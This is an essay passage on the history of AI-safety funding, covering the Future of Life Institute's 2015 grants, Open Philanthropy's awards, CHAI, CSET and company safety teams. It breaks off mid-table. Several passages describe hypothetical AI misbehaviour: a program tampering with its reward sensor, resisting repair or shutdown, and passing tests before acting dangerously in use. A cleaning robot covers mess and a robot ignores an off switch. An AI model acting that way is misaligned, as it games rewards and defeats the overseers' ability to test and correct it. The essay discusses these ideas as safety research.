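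CSER survived on a mix of academic and private funding. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced that a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, and matching gifts from philanthropists and foundations would fund the centre from 2019 to 2024. They thanked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well as older charities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, CSER still could not have recruited the director who started in July 2023 without the institute's funding.

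## The Future of Life Institute and the 2015 grant competition

In 2014, while CSER was still applying for money to hire researchers, one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, set up the Future of Life Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the physicist Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna. Volunteers and an unpaid board did most of the work. The actor Alan Alda moderated the opening event, a panel discussion at MIT that May on the benefits and risks of future technology, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*.

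CSER's founders had recruited famous advisers to avoid seeming flaky. The Future of Life Institute also had Hawking as an adviser, and it chose a cheerful name. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* quotes Tegmark as saying that the institute had decided against "Existential Risk Institute" because it wanted "to emphasize the positive". The headline still emphasized the danger, which suggests that the name only partly worked.

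### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The 79 attendees included leading AI researchers from universities and companies, as well as experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers kept the meeting secret until it was over. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that they invited no journalists and let nobody repeat a speaker's remarks without permission, so that people would talk frankly. Musk and all three founders of DeepMind attended. Tallinn paid for the event, which probably cost less than $150,000, since the institute spent about that much on conferences in all of 2015.

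On 11 January the institute published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", along with a longer document on research priorities. More than 70 people had already signed the letter, and over 8,600 had by the end of the year. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) names some of the first signatories, including DeepMind's founders, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Thomas Dietterich, the president of the main association of AI researchers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed.

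People with such different views could all sign the letter because they didn't have to agree that AI might cause human extinction, or even that machines would ever overtake people. The research priorities included the effects of AI on the economy and the security of ordinary software. The signatures therefore show that many researchers thought safety was worth studying, but not how many of them feared a catastrophe.

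Musk announced his $10 million gift on 15 January. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprints the press release, in which he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them. The letter may have persuaded him that respected researchers would be willing to work on the problem if somebody paid them. It can't have been what convinced him that AI was dangerous, because he had been at the conference and was one of the first to sign.

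### How the competition worked

The institute issued its call for proposals a week later, on 22 January. It offered about $6 million of Musk's money for work lasting up to three years, and kept the other $4 million for later. Small teams could apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. Applicants could request up to $1.5 million to set up a centre for AI policy research.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. Research on a near-term problem could qualify if solving it was likely to be an important first step towards solving a long-term one. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics,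 economics and education. Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads.

Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary, a rough budget and a CV. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, roughly 17 times the money available. Reviewers picked the strongest quarter, and the institute invited those applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these, and a panel of scientists met in late June to make the final choice. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight of the original applicants. It recommended the grants to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid the winners.

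Open Philanthropy became involved during the reviews. Its staff read the early applications and concluded that $6 million would not fund all the promising ones. Around May, they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. After attending the panel's meeting, they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute had to spend Musk's $6 million gift at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. Funding any short projects made it almost impossible to spend the full amount, because a one-year project used money from the first year but had no costs in the other two. Howie Lempel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects, partly to spread their costs over a longer period. Open Philanthropy's own money also made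 it easier to fund short projects.

Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, joined the review panel. He argued for sending 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but wasn't certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. If so, the first round nearly rejected four projects that the panel later funded, which suggests that reviewers could not reliably rank proposals from such short summaries.

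The most damaging mistake may have been pressing applicants to ask for less money. The institute emailed finalists that it expected a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and a still higher rate at $100,000. Smaller grants let the panel support more people, but they also made a 15-page proposal less worthwhile for a busy professor. Some proposals that Open Philanthropy considered strong, from leading institutions, dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy did not know why, but thought the small budgets might have contributed, and might also partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 funded projects had deep networks, which soon dominated AI, in its title.

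The competition also drew heavily on people who already knew each other. Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, helped run it and was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants had worked at FHI or been associated with it, and another was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections and thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety groups. In such a small field, it would have been hard to find knowledgeable people with no ties to the applicants.

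### The grants

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the amount recommended for every winner:

| Size of grant | Number of grants | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $100,000 | 12 | $761,060 |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 11 | $1,443,671 |
| $200,000 to $350,000 | 13 | $3,000,099 |
| $1.5 million | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| All grants | 37 | $6,704,830 |

The smallest grant was $20,000 and the median was $125,000. The $1.5 million for the joint policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge was more than a fifth of the total. No project grant came near the $500,000 limit, and ten of the 32 were below the approximate minimum of $100,000, so applicants seem to have followed the advice about small budgets.

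These amounts add up to $6.7 million, but the institute said at the time that it had awarded $7.1 million. Its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million. Musk's condition may account for some of the difference, if part of his $6 million was left over in the later years. In 2015 the institute paid out only about $2.6 million in research grants, mostly as first instalments.

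The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley. People often work out what others want by watching what they do, and Russell wanted to give machines the same ability, so that an AI could learn human values without a programmer having to write them all down.

Dietterich, at Oregon State University, received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns". A conventional AI system evaluates the possibilities its designers have described and chooses the action with the best expected result. It can fail badly when something happens that its designers did not anticipate. Dietterich planned algorithms that would detect unexpected changes in the world and request help from people. The algorithms would first rule out unsafe actions, then search the rest for the best one.

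The computer scientist Ramana Kumar received $36,750 for a project much closer to MIRI's mathematics. A machine might improve itself only when it can prove that its next version will be safe. If the next version also relies on proofs, the machine needs to know that those proofs can be trusted, because an inconsistent proof system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency. Researchers had found partial ways around this obstacle on paper, and Kumar proposed building them into software to see how well they worked. He worked with Benya Fallenstein, his coauthor on the paper that most impressed the academics who reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy. Kumar and Fallenstein acknowledged in a later talk, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017), that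 proofs about AI in general were premature, because nobody could yet state clearly what an AI should do.

Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650 for almost the opposite approach. He thought proofs about self-improving machines depended on unrealistic assumptions and ran into paradoxes. He proposed that a machine should make small, reversible changes to itself, test them against experience, and keep the ones that worked. This method avoids Gödel's obstacle, but it is safe only if a harmful change becomes apparent while people can still reverse it. Open Philanthropy was glad that the panel had funded such different ideas, since it was too early to know which would be useful.

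Other grants funded work outside computer science. Peter Asaro of the New School received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. The law has trouble with such cases because the machine's makers may be unable to predict what it does, and the machine is not a person anyone can sue. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, illustrated the problem by asking who gets the ticket if a robot runs a red light. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs.

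Liability and jobs are important subjects, but they have little to do with human extinction. Together with grants on autonomous weapons, the financial system and the economic transition to AI, Asaro's and Vardi's grants came to about $600,000, or 9% of the total. It is harder to say how much of the computer science funding counts as funding for work on catastrophic risk. A method that makes a self-driving car more cautious might one day help control a much more powerful machine, or it might only improve cars.

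### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2017

By April 2017 the projects had been running for about a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports, using the institute's figures, that they had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures show that the grantees were active, but they don't measure whether the work made AI safer, and taking part in a workshop can mean as little as giving one talk.

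Open Philanthropy therefore gave its own opinion of the projects. It left most of them unnamed to protect the researchers' reputations. Dewey thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they would probably not have happened without the competition. It was less interested in the six projects on policy and strategy, some of which it thought might have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would have been fairly likely to do similar work without them. Open Philanthropy also expected good results from two grants for rationality training, one to the Center for Applied Rationality and one to a summer programme the center ran.

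These groups include at most 29 of the 37 projects, so at least eight got neither praise nor criticism. Thirteen clear successes out of 37 would be respectable for a first attempt in a new field. But Open Philanthropy had not examined the projects in depth and had little confidence in its judgements. Dewey had also helped administer the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, so he was partly assessing his own work.

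About eight of the projects were below the funding cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is the best estimate of what the extra $1.2 million bought, though the panel might have funded some of these projects without it by giving the others less. Lempel thought the benefits of taking part justified the money, but he was less sure they justified the large amount of time he had spent.

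The low cost of the projects surprised Open Philanthropy. Many lasted three years with an average budget of about $60,000 a year, which was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The institute paid multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for winners to plan hiring or get approval from their universities.

### Relabelled research

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were mentioning AI safety in proposals for work they would have done anyway, without trying to find or solve any of the open problems in controlling AI. It did not say how many of the 37 projects fit this description.

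The design of the competition probably encouraged applicants to add safety to existing projects instead of starting new ones. Almost any research on making AI more reliable was eligible, and applicants did not need to have worked on safety before. This was sensible because the institute wanted newcomers, but reviewers often had no earlier safety research to look at. The full proposal had to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's existing research programme. A professor with $60,000 a year can't easily start a new line of work, because that usually means hiring someone. Adding a chapter on safety to a project that a student has already begun is much easier. The institute tried to guard against this by asking for research that ordinary funders would not support, but reviewers had to take an applicant's word for what would happen without the grant.

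Relabelled work can still be useful. If AI safety needs an existing project on detecting errors, the money helps that project continue, and its author may start to think about longer-term problems. Dietterich's presidential address to the AI association in February 2016 was about making AI robust, which gave thousands of researchers a reason to take the subject seriously. But he had signed the open letter before he applied, and he might have chosen the same topic without a grant. Relabelling is a more serious problem for anyone adding up how much the world spent on AI safety, because it raises the total without adding any safety research.

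The effects on other funders are just as hard to trace. The US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, added language similar to the institute's to one of its calls for proposals after Russell argued for it. Open Philanthropy understood that an official there had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, but did not know whether the grant competition had played a part. It also thought the publicity around the competition might be connected to a military research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no direct evidence. Newspaper articles about AI risk had become somewhat more accurate and sympathetic, but *Superintelligence* could also explain that change.

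The letter is more likely than the grants to have influenced the National Science Foundation, and it cost far less. The conference and letter therefore look like the best value of anything the institute did in 2015, especially since Musk's $10 million followed within days. The grants may still have been necessary for the letter to lead to research, since researchers who agree that a problem matters need time and money to work on it.

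### Asilomar and the second round

Open Philanthropy supported the institute again in 2016, despite some reservations about its plans. In January 2017 the institute held a second large conference, at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) calls a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. All three of CSER's founders gave talks or sat on panels, and some winners of the 2015 competition presented their results.

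The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 statements about AI research, ethics and the longer term. They went further than the 2015 letter, which was mainly a call for research. Under one principle, competing developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under another, efforts against catastrophic risks should be in proportion to the expected harm. Many well-known researchers signed, but the principles were voluntary and had no means of enforcement.

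The institute had planned to spend Musk's remaining $4 million on the areas that looked most promising after the first round. In 2018 it awarded about $2 million to ten projects, this time asking specifically for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could match people across most kinds of thinking. The narrower subject probably left less room for relabelled work, but the round was less than a third the size of the 2015 competition. In July 2021 the institute announced a $25 million grants programme for reducing existential risk, according to Wikipedia, and it now has more than 35 full-time staff.

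## Open Philanthropy and the centres it paid for

Musk's gift made the 2015 competition possible, but he soon moved his attention and money to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which had added $1.2 million to the competition, became the field's largest funder within two years.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, and Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the two organisations, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its money. GiveWell was known for recommending charities with strong evidence behind them, such as the Against Malaria Foundation. In a published 2014 conversation with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky about existential risk, Karnofsky said that GiveWell had started with such charities because the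 data existed, and that it couldn't have done broader work at that stage.

In 2014, Open Philanthropy wanted to commit to a few causes in US policy and global catastrophic risks. It expected each commitment to involve several years of staff time and $5 million to $30 million a year in grants. MIRI, one of the biggest organisations working on AI risk, spent less than $1 million that year.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

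Karnofsky writes in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he first came across the idea of AI risk in 2007. He was most puzzled that almost nobody with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain, probably including the difference between tools and agents. So his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute was partly a guess at what better-qualified people were thinking.

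Over the next few years he tried to find out. In 2013 he and two of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, met MIRI to discuss its strategy. In early 2014 his staff interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says the investigation initially focused on why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments.

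Karnofsky had already become much more favourable by January 2014, when he talked to Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. He called existential risks a great opportunity and said, "There's not nearly enough funding there." When Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before funding work on dangers such as bioterrorism and AI, Karnofsky answered, "less than Good Ventures has". They spoke months before *Superintelligence* came out and a year before the Puerto Rico conference, so neither can explain the whole change.

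Karnofsky still disagreed with them about which disasters mattered. He drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment, which was flat for most of history and has risen steeply since the Industrial Revolution. He argued that nobody really knows what caused the rise, so any catastrophe that interrupted it might end it permanently. He therefore saw little point in distinguishing extinction from other worldwide disasters. Yudkowsky replied that if most of the value lies in the far future, a disaster with a 90% chance of ending that future is ninety times worse than one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the probabilities were mostly guesswork. For bioterrorism and climate change, he drew extinction as a thin slice of a large pie of possible catastrophes.

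AI fitted this picture less well, because Yudkowsky expected it to arrive suddenly and change the course of history. Karnofsky agreed that general AI would probably be one of the big jumps ahead. Muehlhauser suggested that their real disagreement was about how much anyone could work out about the future, and Karnofsky thought this was the main one. He believed that people who simply did good things had a better record than people who tried to plan for distant outcomes. He was also tired of hearing MIRI's supporters end arguments with "if there's even a chance". He thought they should first find out who was already working on a problem, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both agreed that it mattered how neglected a problem was.

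Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference, and sent Howie Lempel and Steinhardt to attend. It then treated the open letter as important evidence, though it didn't know how many signatories had meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. It reasoned that if they had, this was a reason to take the danger more seriously, and if they hadn't, it was concerning that people well placed to examine the question weren't doing so. Reaching the same conclusion either way would be suspicious if nothing could have counted against it. But experts could have explained why the danger was unreal, and Open Philanthropy had found the published attempts to do so unconvincing.

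By 2016 Karnofsky no longer thought he could defer to experts on AI risk, because he had decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risks combined technical and social questions that didn't belong to any branch of computer science. He was surprised that such an important problem had received so little attention, much of it from effective altruists, whose interest in AI he had once considered strange. He had also become less wary of projects that couldn't try something, see how it went and adjust, because he had found many examples in the history of philanthropy of people who achieved a lot mainly by thinking ahead.

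These reasons are mostly about whom to trust and how charity works. Karnofsky did not say that anyone had refuted his argument about tools, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy still listed it among the uncertainties, along with his point about narrower systems. But those doubts now counted less against working on the problem. Karnofsky wrote that his new views were a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take it up. He added that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind and still had a good deal of sympathy for people who held his old views.

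### How AI risk scored

Open Philanthropy compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether more work is likely to help). Berger wrote in 2014 that global catastrophic risks did well on two of these criteria and relatively poorly on the third, presumably tractability.

In early 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first and put AI in a second group with geoengineering, solar storms and work that could reduce several risks at once. It thought AI was possibly the only risk on its list more threatening than pandemics. But few people worked on AI risk, and it was unclear which projects would still need money after Musk's $10 million. Open Philanthropy changed its view after spending a lot of time on its grant that summer to the Future of Life Institute. It decided that AI might justify a full-time specialist and took on Daniel Dewey for a trial.

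Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2016, announced that AI would be a major priority that year and scored it on each criterion. He rated its importance as extremely high. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but was concerned about accidents and about deliberate misuse by governments or terrorists.

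As an example of an accident, Karnofsky described a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable program acting in the real world might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, so that the sensor always showed the maximum. It would then have an incentive to stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching it off. It might not learn this strategy until it had a lot of information about the world, so it could pass every test and become dangerous only in use. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes could still make the risk very important.

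Karnofsky also rated AI risk as highly neglected. The few organisations devoted to it were mostly connected with effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale, now that Musk was concentrating on OpenAI. He acknowledged that the well-funded AI laboratories might do everything useful themselves.

Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He used to think that advanced AI would be so different from existing systems that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. That argument is weaker if the technology might arrive within 20 years, and his conversations with researchers had convinced him that there were already problems worth working on. Even if the first projects failed, they would train people who could help later. He called the cause "reasonably" tractable and thought its importance and neglectedness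 made up for his remaining doubts about tractability.

In 2012 Karnofsky had rejected the argument that a tiny chance of success was enough to justify a donation. He later estimated a 10% chance that the technology would arrive in time to matter. That isn't tiny, so he was not simply contradicting himself, but he gave no figure for the chance that a grant would make the technology safer. His estimate of the timing now looks cautious.

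Before publishing the essay, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk about its plans, making a particular effort to find sceptics. Twenty-five agreed. Most had not thought much about the risks but seemed generally supportive, and Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he expected. This is fairly weak evidence, because a few prominent people who he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. He acknowledged that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber".

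In 2016 Open Philanthropy committed mainly senior staff time. Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make and warned that it might be a long time before the organisation gave large amounts, but it awarded $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017.

### The awards from 2015 to 2019

Open Philanthropy publishes its grants in a database, and the main AI awards for these years are as follows:

| Year | Main awards | Total |
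| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, $1,186,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, about $5.5 million; MIRI, $500,000; George Mason University, $264,525 | $6.3 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI, $30 million; MIRI, $3.75 million; Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, $2.4 million; FHI, $1,994,000 | $38.1 million |
| 2018 | FHI, $12.25 million; MIRI, $150,000 | $12.4 million |
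| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55 million; MIRI, $2,652,500; AI Fellowship, $2,325,000; Steinhardt's research at Berkeley, $1,111,000; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, $705,000 | $61.8 million |
| 2015–2019 | | $119.8 million |

The totals are minimums because they leave out some smaller awards, including those to the research charity Ought and the first class of AI Fellows. The early figures seem nearly complete. In October 2016, the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's AI giving to that point at around $7.5 million, and the first two rows add up to almost exactly that.

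The most doubtful entry in the table is FHI's 2018 award, which also paid for biosecurity and other research. Without it, the total is $107.5 million. The table excludes Open Philanthropy's general support for the Future of Life Institute, $450,000 from 2017 to 2019, because Open Philanthropy classes it under global catastrophic risks instead of AI.

The awards to Georgetown and OpenAI make up 71% of the total, and adding FHI's 2018 award brings the share to 81%. If the missing grants came to another $20 million, Georgetown and OpenAI would still account for about 60%. Without those two awards, the totals for 2016, 2017 and 2019 are all between $6 million and $8.2 million. Most of the rapid growth in the table therefore came from two decisions to fund unusually large organisations.

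Open Philanthropy calls the Georgetown award its largest AI recommendation of 2019 but had counted it in its 2018 review, so someone adding up the annual reviews would put the peak in its AI funding a year earlier. Georgetown had five years to spend the money, and at an even rate it would have spent only about $11 million by the end of 2019.

AI also received a smaller share of Open Philanthropy's giving than its high priority might suggest. In 2019 the organisation recommended over $200 million in funding, including money for GiveWell's top charities. The AI awards in the table for that year, excluding Georgetown's, were only about 3% of that total.

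### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to help lead work on the risks. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, was already doing so. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.5 million over five years to launch a centre that he would direct. That was eleven times what it gave MIRI that year.

The centre aimed to redirect AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial to people. Russell thought the standard way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue, was the problem, because designers will sometimes get the objective wrong. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want, an approach that extended his 2015 project on learning human values from behaviour.

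In one of the first results, from late 2016, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues analysed a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows which case is true, the person will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 6 (60% of 10). The robot therefore has a reason to let the person use the off switch, although nobody has programmed it to value being switched off.

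The result depends on assumptions about both the robot and the person. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. If the person decides at random, waiting is worth only 1, so the robot does better by ignoring them. A confident machine with mistaken beliefs about human values could still resist. But the analysis turns a vague worry into a problem that ordinary AI researchers can work on, which was much of what Open Philanthropy hoped for from a centre led by Russell.

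Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly because of existential risk, though the centre described its own work in terms of beneficial AI. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had noted that Russell shared concerns like Bostrom's about a machine pursuing a flawed goal. Much of the centre's research on learning people's preferences would also be useful for household robots, but its work fits the definition of AI safety better than most academic work does, because Russell was openly trying to keep people in control of machines more capable than themselves.

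The centre also received indirect support. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* describes an award of $705,000 over two years, following earlier support in July 2017 and January 2019. The award paid for machine learning researchers hired by the initiative to work for a year, and for two years of support for the centre. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $11 million more over five years.

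### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Unlike Russell's centre, which was meant to make AI systems safer, the Georgetown centre was meant to advise the people who would have to govern them. It opened in Washington in 2019 with $55 million over five years, about ten times the founding grant to Berkeley. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

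The centre set out to give government officials analysis of how new technologies affect national security, starting with AI and advanced computing. In its first year it studied how immigration rules affected the supply of AI specialists in the United States, and how the country could train more of them and use export controls to preserve its lead over China in advanced computer chips. Existential risk was not the centre's stated subject, and officials could use nearly all this work without believing that AI might end humanity.

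The grant still fitted the plan Karnofsky published in 2016. He wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to consider how governments should respond to transformative AI, and suggested they could start with nearer-term questions such as surveillance and drones. He also thought that regulating AI at the time would probably do more harm than good, and that publicity about the risks might lead to bad laws. A centre that officials trusted on ordinary questions could later advise them on harder ones. Open Philanthropy described this part of its AI programme broadly, as policy work that could prepare society for major advances.

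It is much harder to say whether the centre reduced catastrophic risk. Dafoe had warned that a race between countries could lead them to neglect safety, and research on keeping the United States ahead of China might encourage such a race. But better-informed officials might also handle a race more sensibly. The centre's award makes up 46% of the table, so counting only work explicitly aimed at catastrophic risk would exclude it and almost halve Open Philanthropy's total.

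### The AI Fellowship

Neither centre could do much without trained people. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about Open Philanthropy's strategy, Dewey admitted that growing the field might not be the right approach, but said it at least gave the staff something to measure. The most direct attempt to grow the field was a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning, which began in 2018.

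Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) estimates the cost of supporting that year's eight students at $2,325,000 over five years, or about $58,000 per student a year if all eight drew support for the full five years. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists further classes from 2020 to 2022, at between $1 million and $2.3 million each. A fellowship gives students time to develop an interest in safety and more freedom than a project grant does, but some would have become successful researchers without it.

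### Conflicts of interest

Open Philanthropy's staff often knew its grantees personally. Dewey had worked for FHI and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate of MIRI, and all three received grants. Karnofsky called these connections an advantage in 2016, arguing that the risk of accidental harm made it important to know the people who had thought hardest about the subject. The argument is reasonable, but the same ties that qualified people to assess grants also gave them a reason to favour some applicants.

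Open Philanthropy dealt with this mainly by publishing the ties alongside the grant. In August 2017 a GitHub user, riceissa (2017), collected the names of the staff and advisers in these disclosures. The list covers six of the seven AI awards in the table up to that date, all except the one to Russell's centre. It includes at least six people for MIRI's $500,000 grant, among them Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director; Beckstead, Dewey and Carl Shulman for FHI's 2017 grant; and Dewey and Christopher Olah for the Montreal grant.

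The closest ties were to OpenAI. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

In some cases Open Philanthropy did more than disclose its connections, as with the expert panel for the 2015 competition and the outside reviews of MIRI. These precautions had some value, since the MIRI review was harsh despite the connections. They were harder to arrange for OpenAI, because two of the advisers best placed to assess its work were OpenAI employees.

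Open Philanthropy also let recipients read its descriptions of their grants before publication. This helps to catch mistakes, but it may discourage blunt criticism.

Advisers and staff continued to move into organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Helen Toner, whose name appears in the disclosures for 2015 and 2016, became the Georgetown centre's director of strategy. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* describes the three-year, $1,111,000 award that let Steinhardt pay students to work on robustness and on how machines can learn human values. Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, was a natural choice for the grant. He had also been one of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy decide, four years earlier, that AI risk was worth funding.

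## OpenAI and the safety teams inside companies

By early 2017, three of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were working at companies, Amodei and Christiano at OpenAI and Olah at Google. The fourth, Steinhardt, stayed in academia.

### DeepMind and Google Brain

From the beginning, DeepMind's founders knew the people who worried about AI. Shane Legg, who started the company in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had once worked for Ben Goertzel. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, which helped DeepMind find its first funding. They met Thiel around that time, and his fund became one of the company's first investors. Tallinn and Musk also invested.

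DeepMind's safety team grew mainly at the end of 2016. Jan Leike came from FHI, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, joined at about the same time. In 2017 they and their colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In each of its small worlds, a program learns by maximising a visible score, while the researchers keep a second, hidden score that also measures safety. In one world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. Only the hidden score reflects this. The team tested two modern learning programs and found that neither handled the set of worlds satisfactorily.

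The best-known safety paper of the period came largely from Google Brain, which was then a separate AI group within Google. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked there when they published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016 with Steinhardt, Christiano and John Schulman of OpenAI. They used a cleaning robot to explain five ways in which a learning machine could cause accidents:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
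- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess or close its eyes.
- It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and its owner can't check every item.
- While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

None of this requires a machine smarter than people, and the paper said little about superintelligence. An ordinary machine learning researcher could work on any of the five problems without taking a position on human extinction. Karnofsky's example of a program that tampers with its own reward sensor is a more dangerous version of the robot that closes its eyes. Four of the paper's six authors were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, so the resemblance is unsurprising, and the paper is not independent support for Open Philanthropy's view that useful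 technical work was already possible.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Leike, Amodei and Legg, published a partial answer to the problem of supervision. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the first program's reward. People taught a simulated figure to do a backflip with about 900 choices, although a backflip is hard to define in code, because it is easy to recognise.

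### The billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI started in December 2015 with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. The founders worried about one person or company controlling advanced AI, and OpenAI (2015) promised a nonprofit laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which would share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish. In the launch statement, as reprinted by the Future of Life Institute in *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), OpenAI wanted AI to be distributed as widely "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The version on OpenAI's website now has only "as possible", as did the one Open Philanthropy quoted in 2017.

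The statement named nine funders, including Musk, Altman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud computing business. Together they had "committed $1 billion", though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk suggested that figure, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued the company. Altman and the co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to pay whatever other donors did not. The pledge therefore seems to have depended heavily on Musk's offer.

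The nonprofit's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* compiles, show how much arrived:

| | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
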